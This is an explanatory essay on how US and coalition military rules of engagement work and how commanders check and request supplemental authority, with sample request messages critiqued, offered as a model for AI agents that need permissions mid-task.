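# Requesting Wider Authority: Supplemental Rules of Engagement and Their Use as a Model for AI Agents

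## What rules of engagement are and who can change them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority that set out when, where and how armed forces may use force or take other sensitive actions. Most modern militaries issue them. A commander who needs to do something the rules do not allow must ask a higher headquarters for the authority, and militaries have a formal procedure for making and deciding these requests and sending back the answer. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, face a similar problem when an agent partway through a task finds that it needs a permission it does not have. Whether the military procedure would suit such agents depends on how it works and how well it has served the people who use it.

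American military lawyers take their definition of rules of engagement from joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the US services. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of a handbook for those lawyers, reproduces that definition, under which the rules set the "circumstances and limitations" under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces they meet. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines them more plainly as rules on when, where, how and against whom a force may act. Neither definition fully describes the rules, which govern much more than shooting. Under the standing US rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form, a commander needs the Secretary of Defense's approval to run an operation intercepting ships at sea, to use e-mail for psychological operations, or to send troops with police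 on a counterdrug raid.

### Law, orders and tactics

The law of armed conflict consists of treaty and customary law that protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. It binds US forces whatever their rules of engagement contain, and no commander, secretary or president can lawfully issue a rule that permits what it forbids. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, an opinion piece that attacks the current US defence secretary's views on rules of engagement, treats the law as a minimum standard that policy cannot lower. Human Rights Watch, another critic of Hegseth, takes the same position. Readers need not share their politics to accept it, because the standing rules themselves require US forces to comply with the law in every armed conflict, however the conflict is classified, and to follow the law's principles and spirit in all other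 operations.

Rules of engagement can be much stricter than the law. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who then commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that raised the standard for air strikes in populated areas. According to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), US military analysts later concluded that the directive had contributed to a fall in civilian casualties from airpower. Some of the strikes it ruled out may well have been legal. Because nobody can authorize an action that the law forbids, a request for wider authority is always for something that the law allows but the current rules do not.

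A mission order gives a unit its task, and tactics are how the unit carries it out. If a company is ordered to keep a bridge open, its commander makes tactical choices such as where to put the machine guns and when to relieve the sentries. The rules of engagement determine whether a sentry may fire warning shots at a car that will not stop, and whether the company may call in an air strike. Headquarters above brigade level attach their rules of engagement to the operations order as a classified appendix. Orders, tactics and rules of engagement overlap somewhat, because a superior can use the rules to grant or withhold a particular weapon or tactic.

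The handbook chapter gives political, operational and legal reasons for having rules of engagement in addition to the law, which already sets limits, and the order, which already sets the task. The political reason is that a field commander's decisions can commit a whole country, sometimes when the commander cannot reach anyone senior. The rules let the commander apply national policy even then. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits because it cares about world opinion, wants to limit escalation, or must respect an agreement with the host country.

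Operationally, the rules keep a force from starting a fight by accident, for instance by provoking a potential opponent into what that opponent regards as self-defence. They can also make the limits of a unit's mission clear. Troops abroad on a training exercise, for example, may have authority to use force only to defend themselves. Legally, the rules turn domestic and international law into instructions that troops can follow. For many missions, especially peace operations, that law includes a UN Security Council resolution with its own limits on force, such as Resolution 940 for Haiti or Resolution 1973 for Libya.

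The unit that receives a restriction often cannot tell which of these reasons lies behind it. According to Just Security, soldiers at the lowest tactical levels receive the rules as direct orders, without justification or explanation. A platoon leader who thinks a restriction is pointless may be right, or the restriction may be part of a diplomatic bargain.

### The standing rules and their status

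The permanent US rules are called the standing rules of engagement (SROE). They first appeared in 1994 and were revised in 2000. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, issued the present version on 13 June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. The SROE govern US operations abroad and the air and maritime defence of the homeland. The same document contains a separate set, the standing rules for the use of force, for most military work inside the United States and for guarding bases anywhere.

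Much of the instruction is classified, but its drafters left the core, Enclosure A, unclassified so that US commanders could use it to work out common rules with allies. In June 2022 John Greenewald, who runs a document archive called The Black Vault, filed a freedom of information request. The Department of Defense found 140 pages and released them on 29 August 2023 without the passages it considers classified. The classified parts are marked for declassification on 30 June 2030.

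CJCSI 3121.01B is now more than twenty years old and has outlasted some public criticism. Hegseth told generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that US forces do not fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and he repeated the phrase at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March 2026. Three days later, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* still described the instruction as the main reference for US forces. This is decent evidence that no public successor existed then, but it doesn't rule out a classified amendment, because the Joint Staff distributes the full text only over controlled networks.

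Standing rules apply without an order for a particular operation and stay in force until someone rescinds them. If attackers fire on a US warship during a routine passage abroad, the captain may fire back under the standing rules alone. Mission-specific rules apply to one operation and add to or narrow the standing rules. Commanders and their superiors make these changes through supplemental measures, which are numbered items that each add an authority or a restriction.

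During an embassy evacuation, for example, the standing rules already let the commander on the spot defend American citizens. If citizens of other countries also need rescuing, the Secretary of Defense can approve supplemental measure 009, which authorises US forces to protect and evacuate designated third-country nationals. The troops then treat those people as they would treat Americans.

### Self-defence and mission accomplishment

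US rules divide the use of force by purpose. Force for mission accomplishment is used to carry out a unit's assigned job, and superiors may limit it for political, military or legal reasons. Self-defence is the use of force in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Under the standing rules, every unit commander "always" retains the right to self-defence and also has an obligation to exercise it. Self-defence includes defending other US forces in the vicinity. Supplemental measures cannot remove the commander's right, so the commander never has to send a request before using force in self-defence.

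The first trigger, a hostile act, is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the proper authority has designated for protection. It also covers force used directly to stop or impede a US force's mission or duties, including the recovery of US personnel or vital government property. The second trigger, hostile intent, is the threat of imminent force against any of the same people or property, or the threat of force to impede the mission.

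The standing rules define "imminent" flexibly, stating that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The judgment depends on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time, and a person at any level may make it. A sentry and an admiral may both have to apply this test, and the sentry may have to do so in two seconds.

Suppose a patrol takes fire from a farmhouse. It may shoot back at once, and it may pursue the gunmen for as long as they keep attacking or showing hostile intent. Now suppose the gunmen stop fighting, and that evening the patrol leader learns which village they sleep in. If they no longer pose a threat, a raid on the village counts as mission accomplishment, and the patrol needs rules that permit it.

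Even in self-defence, US forces have limited authority to use force. Where time and circumstances permit, they should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force that exceeds the attack in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what a decisive response requires.

Individual soldiers have less freedom than their commander. When a soldier acts as part of a unit, their self-defence is part of the unit's, and the unit commander may restrict it, for example by ordering troops at a checkpoint not to fire until a sergeant gives permission. Defending foreign troops or foreign civilians counts as collective self-defence, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise. A US unit that sees an ally under attack therefore has no authority to defend the ally on this basis unless one of them has already granted it.

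A declared hostile force is any military, paramilitary or civilian force, or any terrorists, that the appropriate US authority has declared hostile. US units may attack members of that force on sight, without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. The handbook chapter describes this as a shift from conduct to status, since the basis for attack is who the person is rather than what the person is doing. Members who surrender, or who are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness, stay protected. Because a declaration permits so much, US rules let only a few authorities make one. The paragraph that lists them is among those the Department withheld from the public.

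The chapter also warns lawyers that the line between self-defence and mission accomplishment is not always clear and can look different from different levels of command. Units have a reason to argue about where the line is, because only one side of it requires permission.

### The chain of command

For most purposes the chain starts with a unit commander, such as a ship's captain or the head of a battalion. Above the unit there is often a joint task force, a headquarters that a superior sets up for one operation and that commands units from several services. The task force typically answers to a combatant commander, a four-star officer with responsibility for a region or a function; the head of US Central Command, for example, oversees operations in the Middle East. Combatant commanders report only to the Secretary of Defense and the President. (The Trump administration now uses the title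 Secretary of War. The 2005 text has the older one.)

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues the standing rules, but the Secretary of Defense approves them. Combatant commanders send requests for additional measures through the Chairman to the Secretary, who decides them.

The handbook chapter sorts supplemental measures by who can approve them. Some need the President or the Secretary, some need a combatant commander, and subordinate commanders can adopt the rest themselves unless a superior has withheld the power. The instruction consistently reserves measures 001 to 099 for the Secretary, but its numbering is otherwise slightly inconsistent. Its opening pages describe 100 to 599 as the measures commanders use to impose limits, while its enclosure on supplemental measures opens 200 to 699 to commanders below the combatant commander. Still, the measures that senior officials keep for themselves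 mostly permit something otherwise off limits, and those they leave to subordinates impose restrictions.

Commanders at any level may tighten Secretary-approved rules without asking permission, but they must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the Secretary could believe that a unit holds an authority that a headquarters in between has removed. To loosen a rule, a commander must get approval from someone with the power to grant the measure, who may be several levels up.

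Senior officials can also widen authority without a request. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a directive easing policy limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. The change gave commanders more freedom to authorise such attacks themselves and widened the range of people they could target.

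Commanders at as many as nine subordinate levels may amplify the standing rules before they reach the troops, according to Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer quoted by Just Security. Each level's version must stay within the limits of the one above it, down to the card that soldiers carry.

Coalitions add a second set of rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a common reference for this purpose, written by officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and published under the auspices of an international humanitarian law institute in Italy. US troops under a multinational commander follow the multinational force's rules for the mission if the Secretary has ordered it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. If the two sets of rules seem to conflict over self-defence, the troops refer the question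 up the US chain of command and follow the US rules until they get an answer.

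## Checking whether the authority is already held

Before asking for wider authority, a commander has to find out whether the force already has it. Rules of engagement can't list every weapon, tactic and situation, so the answer often depends on how to interpret what they leave out. The US standing rules and the *Sanremo Handbook* treat such omissions in opposite ways.

### Permissive and restrictive defaults

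The US standing rules for operations abroad are permissive by default. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic available for the mission unless it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, or unless a supplemental measure restricts it. A commander on the scene therefore does not have to request authority for each weapon and tactic available to the unit. The instruction that the Department of Defense released is meant to give commanders as much flexibility as possible and to keep troops from hesitating over whether they may use force.

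Under a restrictive default, commanders may do only what someone has granted. Cole and colleagues chose this approach for the *Sanremo Handbook*. If the rules for an operation do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to carry it out, apart from individual and unit self-defence. The handbook makes an exception for freedoms of navigation and overflight, such as a ship's right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea. Forces may exercise those freedoms without a specific rule unless someone has restricted them. (A developer who gives a software agent a list of permitted tools is also using a restrictive default.)

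The restrictive approach makes sense for a coalition. Governments choose rules for a multinational force from the handbook, and some of its options contradict each other. A rule may be missing from the final list because one of the governments rejected it, so treating its absence as permission would be risky.

The United States itself uses a restrictive default at home. Under the standing rules for the use of force, which are in the same 2005 instruction, any weapon or tactic the rules do not approve needs the Secretary's approval. For example, troops under these rules may not fire warning shots inside the United States except to protect Navy and other naval service vessels. Even then, they may fire only over water, with a clear line of fire, and when they have no other reasonable way to find out what an approaching boat's crew intends without adding to the danger.

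Commanders have to look up the particular weapon or tactic whichever default they work under, because a permissive default does not make every item easier to use. The domestic rules list pepper spray and CS, a tear gas, among the things troops may use in operations other than war. Abroad, troops need authorisation for riot control agents, and the instruction includes a sample request from a task force commander who wants to use pepper spray to protect the force's people and buildings.

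### The numbered tiers

For US forces abroad, a supplemental measure's number is the first clue to who controls it. The Department withheld the text of most measures but left a few readable, and others appear in the instruction's sample messages.

| Measures | Who may adopt them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 001 to 099 | The Secretary of Defense | 023 lets combatant commanders approve products for psychological operations |
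| 100 to 199 | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the power | 110 permits riot control agents |
| 200 and up | Subordinate commanders, unless a higher authority withholds the power | 257 keeps US forces at least 50 nautical miles from two countries' coasts |

These numbers apply only to the rules for operations abroad. In 2005 the domestic rules had no numbering scheme, so a commander who wanted more authority at home had to describe it in words, and the request went to the Secretary.

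It probably doesn't matter whether the numbers end at 599 or 699, because the last hundred are for space operations and contained no measures when the instruction came out. But the opening pages describe the measures from 100 up as limits, while measure 110, on riot control agents, grants an authority. A commander who relied on that description might conclude that using these agents needs no approval. The instruction's planning guidance puts the boundary between authorities and limits at 200, which fits the rest of the document better.

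Reserved measures mostly permit and delegated ones mostly restrict because the default is permissive. A battalion commander may already use any lawful weapon that nobody has reserved or restricted, so a measure permitting an ordinary rifle would add nothing. Measures at that level are therefore useful mainly for restricting what the commander may do. Reserved measures cover actions the commander may not take without approval, so they are useful for giving permission.

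*Rules of Engagement* slightly overstates the case when it describes the delegated measures as all restrictive, because commanders may also use a measure to authorise an action explicitly if the situation requires clarity or someone asks for it. In one sample message, a combatant commander uses measure 288 more as an instruction than a restriction, to have US forces warn off intruders from the fictional country of Orange.

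### The order of checks

The commander must first find out whose rules apply, which can depend on who controls the unit as well as where it is. Marines guarding US embassies can work under the rules of the department that directs them, if the Secretary has authorised it. A Navy ship under Coast Guard control follows the Coast Guard's policy on warning shots and disabling fire, which is meant to stop a vessel without sinking it.

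If someone is attacking the unit or about to attack it, the commander can act in self-defence and skip the rest. For other uses of force, the handbook chapter lists the sources that a military lawyer should consult before briefing a commander, and the instruction has a similar list for planning staffs. Put together, and with the *Sanremo Handbook*'s retained rules added, they give roughly this order:

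1. Check the law, including the law of armed conflict, US law, any agreement with the host country and any UN resolution behind the mission. If the law forbids the action, nobody can grant it.
2. Check the standing rules, including the part on the type of operation, such as land or maritime operations. The action may be one that the Secretary or a combatant commander has reserved.
3. Check the theatre rules, which a combatant commander issues for a whole region.
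4. Check the mission rules in the operations order, and any later messages that changed them.
5. Look for restrictions that headquarters in between have added on the way down.
6. Look for retained rules, which a force may use only when a named commander gives specific approval. In the format that Cole and colleagues recommend, a note attached to the rule names the level of command that has to approve.

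Under a permissive default, the commander has the authority only if the law allows the action and no other check turns up an obstacle. A single restriction at any level makes a request necessary. Under a restrictive default, the commander has to find a grant in the rules and confirm that nobody has narrowed or retained it. In both cases, the commander has to check beyond the mission rules, even if they look generous.

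Some of these checks need repeating more often than others. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper from a training division that observes US headquarters, treats the law on the use of force as fairly stable and policy as liable to change suddenly. The rules can change especially often in the first few days of an operation. The handbook chapter advises lawyers to review the message traffic periodically in case they missed a change, and to stay in touch with lawyers at higher headquarters, who may know that one is coming. Headquarters number their rules messages in sequence, so it is easier to tell which is the latest.

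Some staffs also keep an authorities matrix, a chart showing who can approve each action or which authorities the force has for each kind of mission. Joint Staff J7 recommends these charts as a supplement to legal advice and warns against using them as a substitute.

A commander who passes all six checks may still have orders about when to use the authority. In Iraq and Afghanistan, senior commanders issued tactical directives on direct and indirect fire. These directives guided how troops used the force that the rules allowed, without changing the rules. If a directive is the only obstacle, the commander needs whoever issued it to change it or make an exception, and should not request a supplemental measure.

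### A mortar strike under both defaults

In an invented case, a battalion is fighting abroad against a declared hostile force. A drone finds the enemy's ammunition store in an uninhabited valley, but then bad weather forces it to leave. The battalion has mortars within range, but nobody can watch where the rounds land, so firing them would be unobserved indirect fire. The store is a lawful target, but it poses no imminent threat, so the battalion cannot rely on self-defence. The battalion's rules of engagement contain nothing about mortars or indirect fire.

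Under the US standing rules, the battalion commander looks for a reservation or restriction, finds none at any level, and may fire without asking. Under the *Sanremo Handbook*'s approach, a commander with the same weapon, target and written rules has to look for a grant. The handbook offers optional rules on indirect fire in its Series 27, but this battalion's rules include none of them, so the commander must assume that the authority is missing and ask for it.

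Now suppose the joint task force commander had restricted unobserved indirect fire, as one does in an example from the handbook chapter. The combatant commander's rules still do not mention such fire, so a battalion commander who read only those rules would fire without authority. The battalion needs permission under either default. The US commander can ask the task force first, since the restriction came from there.

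In another version, a force that follows the *Sanremo Handbook* has a rule permitting unobserved indirect fire, but the force commander has retained the authority to approve its use. The battalion needs the commander's specific approval rather than a new rule. That approval is usually given by the quickest suitable means, with formal confirmation.

### Needless requests and unauthorised acts

A commander may mistakenly request an authority that the force already has. Lawyers at a higher headquarters may notice and reply that the existing rules are sufficient, so the unit loses only some time. But any headquarters on the way up can also deny the request. A refusal may not strictly remove the existing authority, but few commanders would want to use it afterwards.

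The more serious mistake is to assume that the force has an authority it lacks. Joint Staff J7 warns that when commanders ignore or misunderstand the limits of their authority, others may see their actions as illegitimate or even criminal, and the operation can lose support at home and abroad.

The default affects which mistake is more likely when a staff officer misses a message. Under a permissive default, the message probably contained a restriction, and the unit may do something its superiors have ruled out. Under a restrictive default, it probably granted authority, so the unit asks for authority it already has or does nothing. A government that worries more about unauthorised force than about delay therefore has a reason to prefer the restrictive default, although a unit that does nothing can fail in its mission or lose people.

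A commander may read everything and still be unable to tell whether they already have the authority. Cole and colleagues say that commanders at every level who find the rules unclear or insufficient must immediately seek clarification from higher authority. The handbook chapter is less strict, listing unclear rules among the reasons a US commander may request a supplemental measure. A request for clarification is not needless, even if the commander turns out to have had the authority already.

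If a headquarters under a permissive default keeps answering requests with measures that confirm what its units may already do, subordinates could start to read the rules as a complete list and assume that anything missing from it needs permission. The force would then have moved to a restrictive default without anyone deciding on it.

### Passing the task to a partner

A commander who lacks an authority does not always have to request it, because another organisation may already have it. Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US headquarters that works against drug smuggling, relies heavily on its partners' authorities. Christopher Lamb and Evan Munsing studied the task force in 2011, and Joint Staff J7 quotes their finding that when one member lacks the authority to do something, another member has it. For example, the Department of Defense cannot make arrests or conduct criminal investigations,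 but some of its partners can. Lamb and Munsing wrote that the task force therefore does not have to ask for permission when it chases smugglers.

Coalition commanders can do something similar. Joint Staff J7 found that they did better when they asked a partner country what its forces could do rather than what they could not do. Some staffs put every country's rules and national limits in one chart so planners can see who can take on which task.

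Joint Staff J7 describes this as a search for "the right organization with the right capability based on the right authority" and denies that it is a search for loopholes. That description gives no test for telling the two apart, but the US rules on counterdrug operations abroad come close to one. Troops who support the police may not use their right of self-defence as a reason to take the place of police officers, and they may not add to the force that police use to catch traffickers. The police have to do the job themselves, under their own authority, which the troops do not acquire by working alongside them.

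Whether a handover respects a restriction also depends on the restriction's purpose. The military lacks arrest powers because arrests are the job of other agencies, so having a police officer make the arrest is consistent with the restriction. But if a government has ruled out air strikes near a border to avoid escalation, asking an ally to bomb the same place would defeat the purpose, even if the ally's own rules allowed it. A commander who does not know the reason for a restriction should find out before looking for a partner.

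## Writing a request for wider authority

A commander who lacks an authority, and has no partner who can do the job instead, must send a formal request to a higher headquarters. Any commander in the operational chain may start one. Cole and colleagues call the message a ROEREQ, short for ROE request. Commanders also use it to ask a superior to change or cancel an existing rule.

### Requests that come out of planning

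The Department of Defense treats requests for wider authority as a normal part of planning. Its instruction calls it "natural" for a staff to need more measures as a mission develops, and it includes the search for them in the steps a headquarters follows to choose a plan.

Suppose a task force has orders to hand out food in a city where crowds have overrun earlier deliveries. Its planners have two courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. They could send trucks with small loads to dozens of neighbourhoods at night, or fly everything to a stadium by day, which is faster but will draw a large crowd.

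Under the US process, the staff work out which rules each plan needs. They then war-game both plans stage by stage to find any authority that a higher headquarters normally keeps, and when the troops would need it. The stadium plan needs riot control agents, which require measure 110 from the combatant commander, while the truck plan needs none of the authorities kept by a higher headquarters.

When the staff compare the plans, they must also consider what happens if the superior denies the request. Without riot control agents, the soldiers at the stadium may have little to use between a shouted warning and a rifle. The commander can still choose the stadium, but will know beforehand that the plan depends on someone else's approval. The staff then list any rules in the chosen plan that need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, and send the requests.

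US staffs do not normally put a request in the operations order, though Cole and colleagues note that some countries include theirs in the draft order. The instruction gives no reason for keeping requests out of the order. One good reason would be that troops who see a measure in an order may assume someone has approved it.

Commanders have to keep reassessing the rules after an operation starts, because threats change and enemies adopt new tactics. Joint Staff J7 still advises them to anticipate the authorities they will need and request them early. Its trainers have seen staffs fall behind when they only reacted to events, possibly putting the mission and the troops at risk, but they give no counts or named cases to show how common this is. Early approval also leaves time to train troops on the new rule. Requests for non-lethal measures such as riot control agents need to start especially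 early, because troops often want these measures at the beginning of a mission and they usually take longer to approve and train for.

A commander can also request contingent approval, which is authority that applies only if a specified event happens. In 1983 Captain Ashley Roach of the US Navy complained that "too few planners and commanders seek contingent approval for additional or relaxed rules". Guy Phillips, a Canadian officer, quoted him ten years later in his thesis *Rules of Engagement*. Phillips thought that some of Roach's other criticisms no longer held, such as that the rules were unclear and that only the custodian of the classified documents knew them. He did not say this about the shortage of contingent requests. Roach's complaint is one officer's opinion from more than forty years ago, so it is weak evidence about what commanders do now.

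Phillips recommended exercises with realistic rules because they show a staff which rules are unclear or unworkable while there is still time to get them changed. He cited Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British battle group in the Falklands War. Woodward wrote that 48 hours of exercises with an American carrier group in November 1981 taught him lessons about rules of engagement that directly affected what he did in the South Atlantic six months later.

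Phillips also wanted staffs to write request messages in advance, with blanks to fill in. This saves time on the wording of the rule but not much on the justification, which depends on what has just happened.

### Who drafts the request

In a crisis, the operations staff of a US headquarters are responsible for developing the rules. When there is more time, the plans staff also play a large part. The legal adviser assists both. The Department of Defense gives operations staff the lead because it regards the rules as an operational matter that has to fit the plan. A commander at any level may also set up a planning cell, led by operations staff, to improve requests for wider authority. Cole and colleagues recommend a similar cell that includes policy advisers and, depending on the mission, specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyberspace operations.

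In practice, the lawyer often ends up writing the request. The *Rules of Engagement* chapter in the US military lawyers' handbook says this, and warns that the lawyer cannot do it without a lot of help from the rest of the staff. Joint Staff J7 has seen informal arrangements in which lawyers took too large a role, and found that these were often inadequate when a crisis began.

Phillips favored drafting in a team because the necessary knowledge is spread among specialists. On a warship or in a fighter aircraft, the signs of hostile intent may come from radar warning receivers and other electronic equipment, and only the people who operate it know its limits. Intelligence staff know more than lawyers or operators about an opponent's weapons and tactics. Phillips thought army lawyers could work a little more independently because the threats on land were less sophisticated, though he did not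 recommend it as normal practice. That exception looks dated now that infantry face drones and jamming.

Phillips insisted that the request must come from the commander, whoever drafts it, and that changes to the rules must go through the operational chain rather than the lawyers' own channels. The commander is responsible for the rules and will have to answer for how the unit uses them.

The Joint Staff paper also recommends involving policy advisers and experts from other agencies while the plan is being developed, not only when the draft is ready for review. This is difficult because civilian agencies often have too few people to attend every meeting, and those who do attend may need guidance from their headquarters before they can give a view. Some staffs hold the meetings online and record them for people who could not attend. Legal offices are also short of people, and the better-organised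 ones decide in advance which meetings a lawyer must attend.

### The format, paragraph by paragraph

A standard request is only possible if the sender and the recipient use the same list of rules. According to Colonel Hays Parks, whom Phillips quotes, US rules in 1979 were "in a state of disorganization only slightly short of anarchy". Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, had the peacetime rules standardised. The new version included a list of supplemental measures that a commander could choose from.

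Part of the current US message format is still secret. The format in the *Sanremo Handbook* is public and has five paragraphs. (Another guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, is also for people who develop national and multinational rules.)

The sender puts a serial number above the message's paragraphs. Cole and colleagues number the messages for each operation in sequence, starting with "ROE request serial one". In the US system, each unit keeps one count of the requests it sends and another of the approvals it issues. A combatant commander might answer one unit's request serial one with approval serial five, and another unit's request serial three with approval serial six. Because the numbers don't match, each approval has to cite the request it answers. A staff that receives approvals four and six can also tell that it should look for number five.

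Paragraph 1 contains the background and justification. The commander explains what has happened and why the current rules are inadequate.

Every request must also state the consequences if the superior does not approve the rule. Reasons in favour show that a rule would be useful, but not whether the unit could manage without it. For example, a commander who writes that entering certain waters would help catch smugglers should add that half the illegal cargo will get through otherwise, so that the superior can weigh that loss against the diplomatic harm of going in. The requirement is also a check on the drafters, because a staff that cannot think of any harm from a refusal probably does not need the rule. Commanders who badly want an authority will be tempted to exaggerate, so a superior should give more weight to consequences that someone can verify. Developers could also require an AI agent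 that asks for a permission to state the consequences of a refusal.

In paragraph 2 the commander lists the number and full text of each new rule. The full text is needed because many rules in the *Sanremo Handbook* contain the word "SPECIFY", where the drafter has to fill in a place, a weapon or a group of people. If no existing rule fits, the drafter writes one in plain language and gives it a spare number from the nearest series. US commanders also spell out each measure. A measure's number and meaning are unclassified separately, but a message that contains both is at least confidential.

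Paragraph 3 lists the earlier rules that the commander wants to cancel. If a new rule is meant to replace an old one, leaving this paragraph empty could put two contradictory rules in force at once.

Paragraph 4 is a complete, up-to-date list of the other rules that remain in force. The list makes every message much longer, but a commander has to keep only the latest one. Without it, someone would have to reconstruct the current rules from the original order and every change since, and could easily miss one. The list also lets the superior see how the new rule would fit with the existing ones. If it differs from the superior's own records, one of the two headquarters has missed a message, and they can correct the error before anyone acts on the wrong rules.

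Paragraph 5 is for additional remarks. The format has no separate place for a deadline or for the date the unit will stop needing the authority, so a commander could include either here.

### A request to enter another country's waters

Cole and colleagues include a sample request from a fictional naval force enforcing UN sanctions on a country called Alpha. Warships from a neighbouring country, Bravo, have been harassing the force, and Bravo lets smugglers operate in its territorial sea. The naval commander asks the commander of the multinational force for two rules. Rule 20 D permits force, up to and including deadly force, against forcible interference with the mission. Rule 50 F permits entry into Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling.

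The layout is correct. The commander uses all five paragraphs, gives the full text of both new rules, and lists eight rules that remain in force, noting the two that need a named commander's approval before use. The justification has one sentence about the harassment for 20 D and one about the smuggling for 50 F.

But the commander never states the consequences of refusal, though the handbook requires it. At the end, he writes only that the two rules would "facilitate effective MIO" (maritime interdiction operations). The superior has to guess how much smuggling will continue without 50 F, and whether the harassment is a nuisance or a danger to the crews. The commander may have left this out because Cole and colleagues include the requirement in their general description of requests but not in their outline of the five paragraphs, so a drafter who works from the outline alone will miss it.

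It is also doubtful whether the force needs rule 20 D. Rule 20 C, which is already in effect, permits up to deadly force to accomplish the mission, and that seems to include overcoming people who forcibly obstruct a sanctions patrol. The commander may want 20 D for clarity, since the sanctions are against Alpha and a captain might hesitate to fire on Bravo's warships. That would be a reasonable argument, but the commander doesn't make it. Rule 20 D also may not solve the problem, because it covers countering force and would not apply if Bravo's ships are cutting across the patrol's bows without using force.

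Rule 50 F raises the question of whether the force has specific legal authority to operate in national waters, which Cole and colleagues tell drafters of maritime rules to consider. The commander says the smuggling violates the UN resolution, but does not say the resolution lets foreign warships into Bravo's territorial sea to stop it. If it doesn't, and Bravo has not consented, probably nobody in the chain of command could lawfully grant Rule 50 F.

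The handbook requires every set of rules to include one from each of several compulsory series, but the commander's list in paragraph 4 of the sample also has none from Series 60 on warnings or Series 70 on carrying weapons. Under the handbook's restrictive default, a strict reader could conclude that the boarding parties may not carry weapons. This is surely an oversight in a short teaching example, but a full list lets a reader catch such oversights.

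In the sample reply, the superior grants 20 D but refuses 50 F for now because of pending diplomatic action by the UN Secretary-General. A statement of consequences might not have changed that answer, but the superior would at least have known how much harm the delay was likely to cause.

### A request for pepper spray

The Department of Defense instruction has its own, much shorter sample. In it, a task force commander writes to a combatant commander, with copies to twenty other addressees including the Secretary of Defense, to request measure 110. The measure would let the force use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect its people and facilities. The commander's only stated reason is that a high rate of indiscriminate crime in the task force's area "remains an ongoing concern".

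The request goes to the right person, since combatant commanders control measure 110, and it is clear about what the force wants to protect. The US message has six numbered paragraphs, and this commander marks four of them as not applicable. Judging from the instruction's other samples, one of the four is for cancelled measures and another is for measures that continue. Marking those two as not applicable makes sense if this is the task force's first request and no other measures are in force.

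The justification is poor. The authority is for protecting the task force, and a high crime rate in the area does not show that criminals are attacking it. The commander does not explain why the guards' present equipment is inadequate. The wording also covers riot control agents generally, although the commander gives no reason to think the force needs anything stronger than pepper spray. Joint Staff J7 warns that such non-lethal measures usually need a clearly defined justification, and this one would probably not qualify.

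The commander also doesn't state what will happen if the request is refused. The public part of the US format doesn't show whether a request must include this. But the planning steps require the staff to consider the effects of a refusal, so they should have had an assessment to include.

A better version could still be short. The commander might write that thieves have broken into the fuel depot nine times in a month, that the guards have only rifles and their bare hands, and that two guards were hurt in the last struggle. The commander could then ask to issue pepper spray, and nothing else, to the depot guards for sixty days. According to the handbook chapter, US troops in most operations short of war may not use deadly force to protect property that isn't essential to the mission. If the depot isn't essential and the superior refuses the request, the guards will have to keep wrestling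 with thieves or let them go. The superior would have much better reasons to approve this version, which also asks for less authority.

Both samples are mainly meant to show the layout, and Cole and colleagues say that users must adapt theirs to the circumstances. But busy staffs copy samples, so if neither sample includes the consequences of refusal, many real requests may leave them out too.

### Advice for drafters

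The handbook chapter advises US military lawyers to consider a request from the reviewers' side. The basic rules for an operation usually come from a combatant command or higher, where people have put a lot of thought into them. The reviewers will reasonably believe they have already provided the most suitable rules, so the drafter has to explain why they haven't. The best explanation is often that the unit has a mission the planners could not have foreseen, because a reviewer can then approve the change without accepting that the original decision was wrong.

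The chapter advises particular care with measures that only the President or the Secretary can approve. Officials have already considered these closely, and the chapter says that good reasons to request one are relatively rare. This advice is in some tension with the instruction, which has staffs look for such measures routinely during planning. A junior lawyer who took the chapter's warning too seriously might produce the shortage of requests that Roach complained about. Staffs could follow both by looking for the need routinely but making a request only when they have a strong case.

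Drafters should also avoid requesting authority the unit already has. To check, a drafter can name in the justification the specific reservation or restriction that prevents the action, since the request is unnecessary if none exists.

The chapter also recommends staying in close contact with lawyers at higher headquarters while preparing a request, since any level on the way up can turn it down. Talking to people at those levels can get a borderline request approved or save the unit from working on a hopeless one. The US planning steps have staffs contact their counterparts above, below and beside them as early as the warning order, the first notice that an operation may be coming. Joint Staff J7 adds that commanders do not control policy but can influence it through early discussion with their superiors. One drawback is that if a lawyer at a higher headquarters talks a unit out of a request,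 nobody records a refusal, and senior officials may never learn that the unit wanted the authority.

Finally, the chapter tells drafters to follow the message format. It concedes that this may seem like "form over substance", but argues that a properly formatted message shows reviewers that the unit understands the process. This is a slightly unfair way to judge a request, since a unit with an urgent need can have a clumsy drafter. A better reason to follow the format is that a reviewer may have to send back a request that is missing a paragraph.

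After the message goes out, the staff have to track it. The Department of Defense tells them to catalogue every request and approval. Some headquarters also have a watch officer in the operations centre, often a lawyer, follow each request until the answer arrives.

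## Deciding the request and passing the answer down

A request for wider authority goes up the chain of command to the approval authority, the only person or body that can grant the measure. Any headquarters on the way can refuse the request. For example, if a battalion asks for a measure that only the Secretary of Defense can approve, the brigade, the task force or the combatant command can refuse the request before it reaches the Secretary.

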